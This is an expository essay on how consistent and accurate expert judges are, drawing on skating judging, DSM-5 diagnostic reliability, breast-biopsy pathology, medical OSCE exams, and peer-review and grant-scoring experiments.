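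After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union changed its scoring system and stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It hoped that judges would be less willing to trade votes if they could not check whether their partners had kept their promises. But secrecy also made it harder for journalists and researchers to catch biased judges. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz measured how much skaters gained from having a judge from their own country on the panel, an advantage that reflects both favouritism and vote trading. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that the data covered 16 competitions before the reform and 23 after it. The advantage rose slightly after the reform, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of secrecy because the union changed several rules at once.

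### What scoring rules can repair

Many sports use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Suppose seven judges honestly give a skater 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.2. If one of the judges who gave 8.2 is from the skater's country and gives 9.5 instead, the ordinary average rises from 8.03 to 8.21, but the trimmed mean stays at 8.04 because it drops the inflated mark.

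If one of the judges who gave 8.0 raises that mark to 9.5 in return for a favour, trimming removes only one of the two inflated marks, and the score rises to 8.34. A trimmed mean therefore protects against one extreme judge but not against two who cooperate, and it gives a partisan judge a reason to look for a partner. It also fails against subtle bias, because a judge who adds just 0.1 will usually avoid being trimmed, and each mark that is kept counts for a fifth of the result instead of the seventh it would count for in an ordinary mean.

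Larger panels dilute a single judge's favouritism, but not errors that the whole panel shares. If jurors all mark a pianist down for playing on the first evening, doubling the jury won't help, but varying the order between jurors would. A wine competition can pour the wines in a different order for each judge, so that the effects of order partly cancel out when it averages the scores. A music competition could have some jurors listen to recordings in a different order. Judges also need to score separately, since *Judging the Judges* describes a conformity bias among gymnastics judges who can see each other's marks.

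Gymnastics also scores difficulty separately from execution. Scoring difficulty is fairly close to filling in a checklist, because the rulebook assigns a value to each recognised element and judges mainly have to identify which ones the gymnast performed. Separate scores also stop judges from choosing their own balance between difficulty and execution. Suppose one gymnast gets 6.5 for difficulty and 8.0 for execution, and another gets 5.8 and 8.9. Judges who agreed on all four scores might still disagree about who was better overall. The rulebook adds the two scores, so the second gymnast wins by 14.7 to 14.5. If execution counted half as much, the first would win by 10.5 to 10.25. Like an essay rubric, the rule removes the disagreement but doesn't show that the chosen balance is right, or that a right balance exists.

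Wine, piano and gymnastics judges differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much the criterion matters. A better test is to have the same judges score the same performances on two criteria, such as technique and artistry. In a similar comparison, the 2014 NeurIPS committees agreed much less about a paper's likely impact than about its overall quality. In sport, though, a judge impressed by a difficult jump may also give a higher artistic mark. If the other judges do the same, their artistic marks will agree partly because they all saw the jump, even if they have different ideas about artistry.

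## How consistent are clinicians when they diagnose patients and assess trainees?

Some clinicians now grade AI systems' answers to health questions as well as diagnosing patients. Psychiatrists, like gymnastics judges, use written criteria. Theirs are in the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which lists the symptoms a patient must have to receive each diagnosis. Clinicians also train for years and know that a wrong diagnosis can harm someone, so medicine is a good test of whether written criteria and high stakes are enough to make experts agree.

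### Two interviews with the same patient

Before publishing DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested draft criteria at eleven academic medical centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the results. Two clinicians, assigned at random and unaware of any earlier diagnosis, interviewed each patient separately. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, according to the companion paper, *Part III* (2013). Clinicians asked whatever they would normally ask, then filled in a computer checklist of symptoms. The centres sampled extra patients with uncommon disorders, and the analysis weighted the results to match each clinic's usual mix of patients.

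| Diagnosis | Kappa | Chance that a second clinician confirms it, if 30% of patients receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 85% |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 78% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 77% |
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 0.61 | 73% |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 69% |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 68% |
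| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 62% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 58% |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 50% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 44% |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | 30% |

The last column is 0.3 + 0.7 × kappa. A second clinician would confirm major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, only about half the time. Rarity, which can lower kappa, doesn't explain this result, since 19–37% of patients at the four adult centres that tested the diagnosis had it.

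Some of the disagreement probably came from how clinicians divided up a patient's symptoms. At the Houston centre, most patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety had more than one of these conditions. One clinician might record all four, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They would agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three, even if the patient had told them both the same things.

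Clinicians using the same criteria also agreed much more at some sites than at others. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For a proposed childhood diagnosis, disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, it was 0.49 at a centre with mostly inpatients, but 0.06 and 0.11 at two with mostly outpatients. Inpatients tend to be more severely ill, which may make their condition easier to recognise.

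### How much agreement is enough?

The DSM-5 researchers called a kappa of 0.60–0.79 very good, 0.40–0.59 good and 0.20–0.39 questionable. By those labels, 14 of the 23 diagnoses with precise enough estimates were good or very good. David Kupfer, who led the revision, told Psychiatric News (2012) that this showed clinicians were comfortable using the new criteria.

Critics thought the DSM-5 field trials' labels for reliability were too generous. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, cited a study of children's skin lesions that described a reliability of 0.39–0.43 as "poor". Labels also vary within psychiatry. *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing disorders* describes kappas of 0.44–0.52 as "moderate", on a scale where 0.05 is "slight", while the field trials would have called them good.

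Comparing the DSM-5 results with those for earlier editions is more informative than arguing over labels. The researchers had expected lower kappas than in the DSM-IV trials, which used carefully selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured research interviews. In many of those trials, both clinicians rated the same videotaped interview, so a patient could not give them different answers. The DSM-5 trials accepted patients with several disorders and let clinicians interview them as usual.

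The wording of DSM-5 can't have caused the kappa of 0.28 for major depression, because the criteria had not changed since DSM-IV. For generalised anxiety disorder, agreement was about equally poor under the old and new criteria, so the revision doesn't explain that result either. These findings suggest that earlier trials overstated how well ordinary clinicians agreed about both diagnoses.

Clinicians usually agree more when they use structured interviews, which ask every patient a common set of questions. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* summarises research on the SCID, a widely used structured interview. A meta-analysis found kappas of 0.61–0.81 between raters, while studies that repeated the interview typically found 0.56–0.78. In *Navigating young minds*, a Greek version of an interview for children reached 0.73–0.84,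 though some of those figures are based on as few as three cases.

But a structured interview doesn't guarantee higher agreement. The kappas of 0.44–0.52 came from a semi-structured interview with parents of preschool children, and those for ADHD were lower than the 0.61 that clinicians in the DSM-5 trials achieved with their usual interviews. This may be because preschoolers are harder to diagnose.

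A clinic could also interview patients more than once. By the Spearman–Brown formula, combining two independent interviews would raise the reliability of a depression diagnosis from 0.28 to 0.44, but reaching 0.8 would take eleven interviews.

### Benign, malignant and in between

Pathologists can all look at the same slide, whereas psychiatric patients may describe their symptoms differently to different clinicians. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight American states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, using one slide per biopsy. Three internationally recognised specialists had already diagnosed all 240 separately, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis wherever they differed.

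The slides fell into four categories, from least to most serious: benign tissue; atypia, which is abnormal growth that raises the risk of cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts; and invasive cancer.

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists' readings that matched | Less serious | More serious | Specialists' first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
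| Benign | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

Of the 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the reference diagnosis, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of slides. Atypia made up 30% of the test set, compared with 4–10% of ordinary biopsies. On the other slides combined, pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 87% of the time.

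Pathologists did well at both ends of the range and badly in the middle, much as examiners do with narrow grades. Many benign and invasive slides are far from any boundary, while atypia is a narrow band with a boundary on each side. If slides were spread evenly across that band, a 48% match rate would mean the band was about 1.4 times as wide as the standard deviation of reading error, a little narrower than a history grade.

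Pathologists also contradict their own earlier diagnoses of atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice, months apart. They repeated their first diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS cases, but only 53% of atypia cases. Much of the disagreement about atypia is therefore probably occasion noise, meaning that the same pathologist judges the same biopsy differently at different times.

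Merging neighbouring categories can raise agreement. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies* reports that pathologists correctly diagnosed two similar kinds of breast lesion 17% and 58% of the time. When the two were counted as one condition, 74% of diagnoses were correct. Similarly, in psychiatry, autism spectrum disorder, which combined several older diagnoses, had one of the highest kappas in the DSM-5 trials. Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new category between two existing ones, had a kappa of zero. Merging discards information, so it makes most sense when both conditions call for the same treatment. The breast-biopsy researchers combined two kinds of benign tissue for this reason.

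Errors on benign slides matter more in ordinary practice than in the test, because benign biopsies are so common. Suppose that 65 of every 100 biopsies are benign and 7 show atypia. At the rates in the table, pathologists would recognise three or four of the atypia cases and read eight or nine of the benign ones as something more serious. More than half of all atypia diagnoses could then be of biopsies the panel would have called benign. The real share is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose a harder set of slides than usual.

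### What second opinions and consensus panels add

The pathologists had some sense of when they might be wrong. They said they would want a second opinion for 36% of their readings, and those readings matched the panel 63% of the time, compared with 82% for the rest. But the rest still accounted for 47% of all mismatches, which a hospital would miss if it sought second opinions only when pathologists asked for them.

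Routine review catches some of the others, but it also requires checking many diagnoses that nobody disputes. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* also cites one hospital's review of biopsies before surgery, in which reviewers disagreed with the original diagnosis in 403 of 4,950 cases, or about 8%.

The benefit of extra readers depends on how a hospital combines their opinions. If every atypia slide had the spread of readings shown in the table, at least two out of three pathologists would choose atypia only 47% of the time, no better than one pathologist alone. Taking the middle of the three readings would give atypia 64% of the time, because one reading that is too low and one that is too high leave atypia in the middle. The spread differs between real slides, and extra readers won't help with a slide that most pathologists misread.

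Experts can also discuss their differences, as the three specialists did. They had independently agreed on 180 of the 240 slides. Only 70 of their 720 first readings differed from the final diagnoses, so a majority vote would have produced the final diagnosis for at least 50 of the 60 disputed slides.

Two of the specialists at first missed a tiny area of invasive cancer on one slide, so a vote would have given the wrong diagnosis. The panel confirmed the cancer when they met. Discussion could correct the error where averaging could not, because a specialist could point to a spot on the slide and the others could check it. Grant reviewers who disagree about a proposal's importance have much less evidence that they can point to in this way.

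The specialists' own first readings matched the final diagnoses 90.3% of the time, but this exaggerates their advantage over the other pathologists, because they helped to decide what those diagnoses would be. There was also no evidence that their diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better. For 17 slides on which the specialists had initially differed, their final diagnosis was not the most common one among the other pathologists, but using the most common diagnosis as the reference for those slides changed the results very little. A consensus panel's diagnosis is a careful and fairly stable standard, but a pathologist who disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

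### The luck of the case

Doctors who assess trainees have to judge how well a student would treat patients in general after watching the student with only a few. Many medical schools use an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between stations and do a different task at each, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. An examiner at each station scores them with a checklist or rating scale.

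A student who handles chest pain well may be poor at examining a knee. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* notes that the correlation between performances on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1–0.3. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) studied 278 Mexican students who each took an exam with 18 six-minute stations. Overall differences between students accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in station scores, while differences in which stations each student did well or badly on, together with random error, accounted for 51%. Each station had one examiner, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the case from that of the examiner.

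Other studies can make that separation. *The reliability and validity of a portfolio designed as a programmatic assessment* covers six tasks from a clinical placement. The match between student and task accounted for 49% of the variance, differences involving the assessors for 29%, and general differences between students for 11%.

*A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview* gives an even clearer example. Two judges scored 29 people on three short scenarios used in medical school admissions. The variance was 0.765 between people, 0.938 for the match between person and scenario, and 0.125 for the residual. Differences involving the judges alone were close to zero. For s scenarios and j judges,

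reliability = 0.765 / (0.765 + 0.938/s + 0.125/(s × j))

With three scenarios and two judges, the reliability is 0.70. As with essays on different topics, adding tasks helps more than adding judges. Doubling the judges leaves the reliability at 0.70, while doubling the scenarios raises it to 0.82. Even with a single judge, six scenarios would give 0.81.

Adding stations can improve an exam's reliability more than adding examiners to each station, even when examiners are the larger source of error. Hara, Ohta and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility and reliability of the pandemic-adapted online-onsite hybrid graduation OSCE in Japan*, analysed five years of exams at Kanazawa University. In 2021, the variance from the pairing of student and examiner was 0.059, compared with 0.035 for the pairing of student and station. An extra station can reduce both sources of error because it normally brings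 at least one new examiner as well as a new case. The middle two rows below were calculated from the published components.

| Stations | Examiners per station | Total examiners | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.82 |

Spreading the same six examiners over six stations is almost as good as hiring six more, but the school would still have to pay for the extra rooms, actors and time.

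Medical schools may be able to save money by using older students as examiners. Möltner, Lehmann and colleagues (2020), in *Formative assessment of practical skills with peer-assessors*, studied an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) in Heidelberg that did this. The student examiners' marks correlated at 0.89 with those of staff who assessed the same performances. The exam had a reliability of 0.65 with four stations and would have had 0.82 with ten.

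Standardisation seems to matter less for clinical exams than for essays. *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) compares the reliability of several kinds of clinical exam at different testing times. An OSCE had a reliability of 0.54 after one hour and 0.82 after four. A much less standardised oral exam about patient cases had a reliability of 0.50 after one hour and 0.82 after four. Each figure comes from a single study, so small differences mean little, but the OSCE's advantage over older exams may have come mainly from testing candidates on more cases.

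### When examiners agree but the exam is unreliable

Examiners can score consistently with each other even when an exam's total scores are very unreliable. *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination* covers a nuclear medicine OSCE from 2019 to 2024, in which 22 of 30 pairs of examiners scored consistently with each other. In 2023, the correlations between paired examiners ranged from 0.46 to 0.87, but Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of the total from how strongly scores at different stations correlate, was 0.05, compared with 0.76 in 2020. Trainees earned 86–91% of the marks on average, so the real differences between them may have been small.

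Adding a second examiner to a station can look more useful than it is, because it only makes the marking of that particular scan more reliable. In *A brief peer-assessed OSCE for evaluating undergraduate abdominal ultrasound training*, a second examiner raised the reliability of the mark from 0.78 to 0.88 at one station and from 0.73 to 0.84 at another.

Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, found that scores for communication skills were more reliable than scores for clinical skills within a single exam station, but less reliable across stations. An examiner who likes how a student talks to one patient may mark several aspects of that conversation generously, but the student might be awkward with the next patient.

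The number of stations doesn't fully explain how reliable an exam is. *Impact of station number and duration time per station*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Peng, Luo and colleagues, found alphas ranging from 0.43 to 0.93. Exams with five to ten stations of less than ten minutes each had the highest average alpha, 0.88, although the Spearman–Brown formula predicts higher alphas for exams with more stations. But different schools ran these exams for different students, so the comparison can't show how adding stations would affect one school's exam.

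*Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* found that the ratings students received for their everyday clinical work on hospital wards depended mainly on who rated them. Differences between occasions, including which patient the student saw, accounted for less than 18% of the variance. Supervisors may form a general opinion of a student and give much the same rating each time, whatever happens with a particular patient. If so, more ratings from the same supervisor would add little, and the student would need ratings from several supervisors.

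## When the truth is known, how often are experts right?

Two markers can agree on an essay's grade and both be wrong, so to test whether judges are right, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Medical journals have created such cases by planting mistakes in papers, then counted how many the reviewers reported.

### Nine planted errors

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the largest of these experiments, in which 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, took part. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent the papers out one at a time. All three reported randomised trials, which assign people or clinics to different treatments by chance. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about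 30%. They found a smaller share of the minor errors, between 0.85 and 1.09 out of five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022).

Reviewers caught biased randomisation most often. In a trial with this flaw, something other than chance influences who gets which treatment, so the groups may differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed out the flaw, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, perhaps because spotting them takes knowledge from outside the paper, while biased randomisation can be found in the methods section.

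Some reviewers found many more errors than others. On the first paper, the number of major errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally likely to report any given error, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4. So at least half of the variance came from differences in the reviewers' skill, effort or willingness to write a long list.

Lists of errors also combine differently from scores, because an editor who can check a reported error needs only one reviewer to notice it. If each of three reviewers independently had a 30% chance of reporting each error, at least one of them would report it 66% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because errors that one reviewer misses tend to be hard for the others to notice.

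Other experiments had similar results. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews two from 1998. At an emergency medicine journal, 203 reviewers read an invented trial of a migraine treatment and missed 68% of its ten major errors. In an earlier BMJ experiment, reviewers reported about two of eight planted errors, whether or not they knew the authors' names or had to sign their reviews. People also miss errors that nobody planted. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

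Reviewers reported roughly two or three serious problems whether a paper contained eight, nine, ten or 39. That could be a coincidence, since the errors differed in how hard they were to find, but it could also be because many of them stop once they have listed a few problems.

### Did reviewers miss the errors or stop listing them?

At least one reviewer did stop listing errors early. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalls reviewing the BMJ paper with eight errors without knowing it was a test. Greenhalgh told the editors that the paper had fatal flaws, listed three and offered more detail, which they never requested. Boudreau likewise treats the number of errors a reviewer reports as a lower bound on the number the reviewer noticed.

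Reviewers' recommendations partly support this defence, because they suggest that a reviewer who lists a third of the errors can still see that a paper is bad. The BMJ researchers considered rejection the right verdict on all three papers, and 76% of the reviewers without special training recommended rejecting the second. At the emergency medicine journal, only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended acceptance.

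But stopping early cannot explain the low error counts in reviews that didn't recommend rejection. Those reviewers had less reason to cut their lists short, yet they found fewer errors than the reviewers who rejected the paper, and more than 60% of them failed to mention the biased randomisation. Some of the low counts therefore come from reviewers who stopped after finding enough to reject the paper, and some from reviewers who missed serious flaws. If each of three reviewers independently has a 76% chance of recommending rejection, a majority will do so about 85% of the time, and about one in seven papers this flawed will get through.

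The rejection rates would be better evidence of skill if the BMJ had also sent some reviewers the same papers without the planted errors. As it was, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Boudreau suggests testing versions with different numbers of errors, including none, to see whether more errors lead to more rejections.

Reviewers also look harder for errors when they dislike a result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals either a version of a trial in which the treatment worked or one in which it made no difference. Reviewers of the second version found more errors and gave lower marks for identical methods. In a much smaller experiment from 1977, which Boudreau also reviews, about 31% of reviewers noticed a contradiction in a paper when its results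 supported its hypothesis, compared with 71% when the results went against it. Because reviewers share this bias, adding more of them would only make a journal favour positive results more consistently.

### Does training help?

The BMJ papers were part of a training experiment. After everyone had reviewed the first paper, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) randomly assigned the reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-teaching package or no training.

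| Training | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-teaching package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 |

The trained reviewers did significantly better on the second paper, which they received two to three months after training. On the third, about six months later, the researchers detected no benefit after adjusting for reviewers' earlier performance and for making several comparisons.

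Both groups found more errors than before, but the untrained reviewers improved more, possibly through practice, which narrowed the gap to about half an error. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports an average of 3.25 errors found with training and 2.7 without, for 418 reviewers in what is evidently the same trial. It estimates, with low certainty, that the true difference is between 0.2 and 0.9 errors. Training may therefore have a lasting effect, but trained reviewers still missed most of the nine errors on average.

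Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. There was no sound paper for comparison, so we can't tell whether reviewers had become more perceptive or just harsher.

Choosing a reviewer with the right skills may improve peer review more than giving reviewers a short course. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which covers 22 randomised trials, found little evidence that training or checklists help. Two trials at the same journal found that adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final papers.

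The experiment also offers a small comparison of how closely people agree on clear-cut and less clear-cut judgments. Two researchers who independently counted the errors in each review had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, while two editors who rated the quality of the same reviews had one of 0.65.

### Do high scores predict later success?

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice faults. Journals and funders also want to know which work will prove important, so researchers have compared reviewers' scores with how the work turned out years later.

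Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014, the year of the first duplicate-committee experiment. Among the 414 accepted papers, the average quality score correlated at only 0.05 with later citations (measured on a logarithmic scale), which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

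Part of that contrast comes from selection. Suppose that scores and citations followed bell curves and correlated at 0.30 across all submissions, and that the conference accepted the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among the rejected papers but 0.15 among the accepted ones, whose scores cover a narrower range. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below that. Area chairs' decisions could explain some of the remaining gap. They may accept a paper with middling scores because they see a strength that the scores don't reflect, so the accepted papers with the lowest scores may be better than their scores suggest.

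The same problem is worse for grants, because nobody can count the discoveries of a project that was never funded. Li and Agha had found that, among more than 130,000 projects funded by the NIH, those with better review scores tended to be more productive. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 projects that had ranked in the top fifth of applications, because the NIH now seldom funds anything lower. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one project were picked from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited project would have the better score about 54% of the time. Of the projects with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

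The narrow range of scores only partly explains the weak correlation. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.09 within the top fifth (the square root of 0.0078, the exact share of variation explained) corresponds to only about 0.19 across all applications. A weak correlation can still matter to a funder with thousands of grants. Each step down the percentile scale went with an average of 9.6 fewer citations, so ten steps went with 96 fewer, and the median project in the group had only about 128. The scores are of very little use for predicting which of two projects will do better, but considerably more useful for comparing two large groups of projects. Even this may overstate their value, because newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations for reasons unrelated to reviewers' judgment, as Fang and colleagues note.

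Citations are a doubtful measure of quality. Houghton reports that The Lancet's 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine had 643 citations before the journal retracted it and 820 afterwards, some of them presumably from people refuting it. Papers in crowded fields collect more citations than equally good papers in small ones. Acceptance at a famous conference can itself bring a paper citations.

NeurIPS reviewers' quality scores were not meant to predict citations, but reviewers also rated each paper's likely impact. Among accepted papers, these impact ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations. If so, the higher correlation reflects how clearly the papers were written and doesn't show that confident reviewers judge papers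 more accurately.

### When can experts trust their intuition?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long held opposing views of expert judgment. Kahneman studied its errors, while Klein studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions without being able to explain them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agree that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

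Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues found that some could recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test came back positive. The babies showed signs of illness, and the nurses had seen many cases and learned how they turned out. People who forecast political events decades ahead fail the first condition, because there may be no cues that would let anyone do it well.

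Of the professions covered so far, gymnastics judging probably comes closest to meeting both conditions. A bent knee looks much the same in every routine, and judges can watch a recording afterwards to see what they missed. Pathologists get useful feedback about invasive cancer if later surgery confirms it. They get much less about atypia, which only raises the risk of cancer, so a patient who stays healthy doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong. The same professional can be skilled at one part of the job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite a review by James Shanteau that lists physicians among both the professions with real expertise and those without it. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists appear only on the second list.

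Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment that shows how much inconsistency can reduce experts' accuracy. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then compared their answers with independent diagnoses. He also built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied each clinician's approach consistently.

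Essay examiners get plenty of feedback from seeds, but it teaches them to match senior examiners, who may be wrong. Wine judges rarely find out that two glasses came from the same bottle. Peer reviewers may never learn what happened to a paper they rejected, which may be why experience seems to help them little. *Peer Review*, an overview of journal practice, cites a study in which no kind of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed.

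Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true.

Experts cannot tell whether their judgments are right from how sure they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, but he continued to feel certain.

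### Why rejecting is easier than ranking

Boudreau reviewed 52 experiments on peer review and concluded that it filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why. Biased randomisation is a flaw in any trial, so a reviewer can learn to recognise it, and one such flaw may be reason enough to reject a paper. The importance of a sound paper depends partly on what other scientists later do with it, and the cues that predict this are much less regular.

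Some of the asymmetry comes from the size of the gaps in quality. It is easier to tell a paper that deserves 40 out of 100 from one that deserves 85 than to tell an 85 from a 90. Reviewers don't need to rank the worst papers against each other, but they would probably struggle with that too.

Reviewers also make serious mistakes, both rejecting strong papers and accepting weak ones. The most-cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 now has more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted that year. And peer review only works if journals actually carry it out. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake cancer paper with elementary flaws to 304 open-access journals, and 157 accepted it.

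Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could ask reviewers only to identify the top fifth of applications, then choose among those at random or according to its own priorities. In their data, applications in the top two percentiles received significantly more citations than the rest, which is an argument against a pure lottery. Reviewers may be able to recognise a few exceptional proposals even though they cannot usefully rank the many good ones below them.

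## Is disagreement always error?

A reviewer who overlooks biased randomisation has made a mistake, and a colleague can prove it by pointing to the methods section. When two reviewers agree on every fact about a sound paper but disagree on whether a conference should accept it, it is less clear that either is mistaken. The calculation behind the √r ceiling doesn't distinguish these cases, because it assumes that each item has one true quality and treats any difference between a rating and that quality as noise.

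Judges can give the same work different scores for at least four reasons:

| Why the judges differ | Example | Is someone wrong? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of them missed something | Only one reviewer sees that a proof is invalid | Yes | Let judges check each other's findings |
| They use the scale differently | Both see the same faults, but one calls that a 3 and the other a 5 | Not about the work | Adjust for each judge's habits, or ask for comparisons |
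| They weigh the criteria differently | One cares most about originality, the other about rigour | Not obviously | Score each criterion separately and choose the weights openly |
| The question has more than one right answer | A joke is offensive on one reasonable reading and harmless on another | No | Make the question more precise, or let judges give several answers |

Averaging scores treats all disagreements alike, which can be a serious mistake. If one reviewer notices that the proof of a paper's main result is invalid and gives the paper 2 out of 10, while three others miss the flaw and give it 8, the average is a respectable 6.5.

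### Why the NeurIPS committees split

After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the conference, followed up on the 203 papers that only one of the two committees had accepted. They showed the area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what they now thought. Answers came back for 99 of the papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

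The comments showed that some committees disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how much its limitations mattered. In other cases, one committee found a significant problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

The 7% may understate how often a committee was wrong. Without the borderline papers, only 7 of 52 respondents (about 13%) sided with the other committee. If seeing both sets of reviews had made the right answer obvious for each of these papers, about half of the respondents should have done so. Either many of them were reluctant to change their minds, or many of the papers had no obvious right answer. We can't tell which from the survey, because both committees replied for only 18 papers.

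The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. Among the papers that had split the committees, it rejected only four because of such a flaw. For two more, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both. Few of the splits therefore arose because one committee had missed something that clearly ruled a paper out.

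### Same weaknesses, different scores

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) compared reviewers' written criticisms with their scores in a simulated NIH grant review (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*). Pier says in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that individual reviewers were "internally very consistent" but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

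Suppose two reviewers each find two weaknesses in one proposal and four in another. On the NIH scale, where lower is better, one reviewer scores the proposals 2 and 4, and the other scores them 4 and 6. Their scores differ, but they agree on which proposal is better and by how much. Subtracting each reviewer's average from their scores would remove the disagreement.

That adjustment wouldn't help if one reviewer thought a vague statistical plan was a minor weakness and the other thought it was disastrous. They could list the same weaknesses and still rank the proposals in opposite orders. Counting weaknesses can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from a difference in how reviewers use the scale, because a minor weakness and a disastrous one each count once. The finding could reflect either cause, or both.

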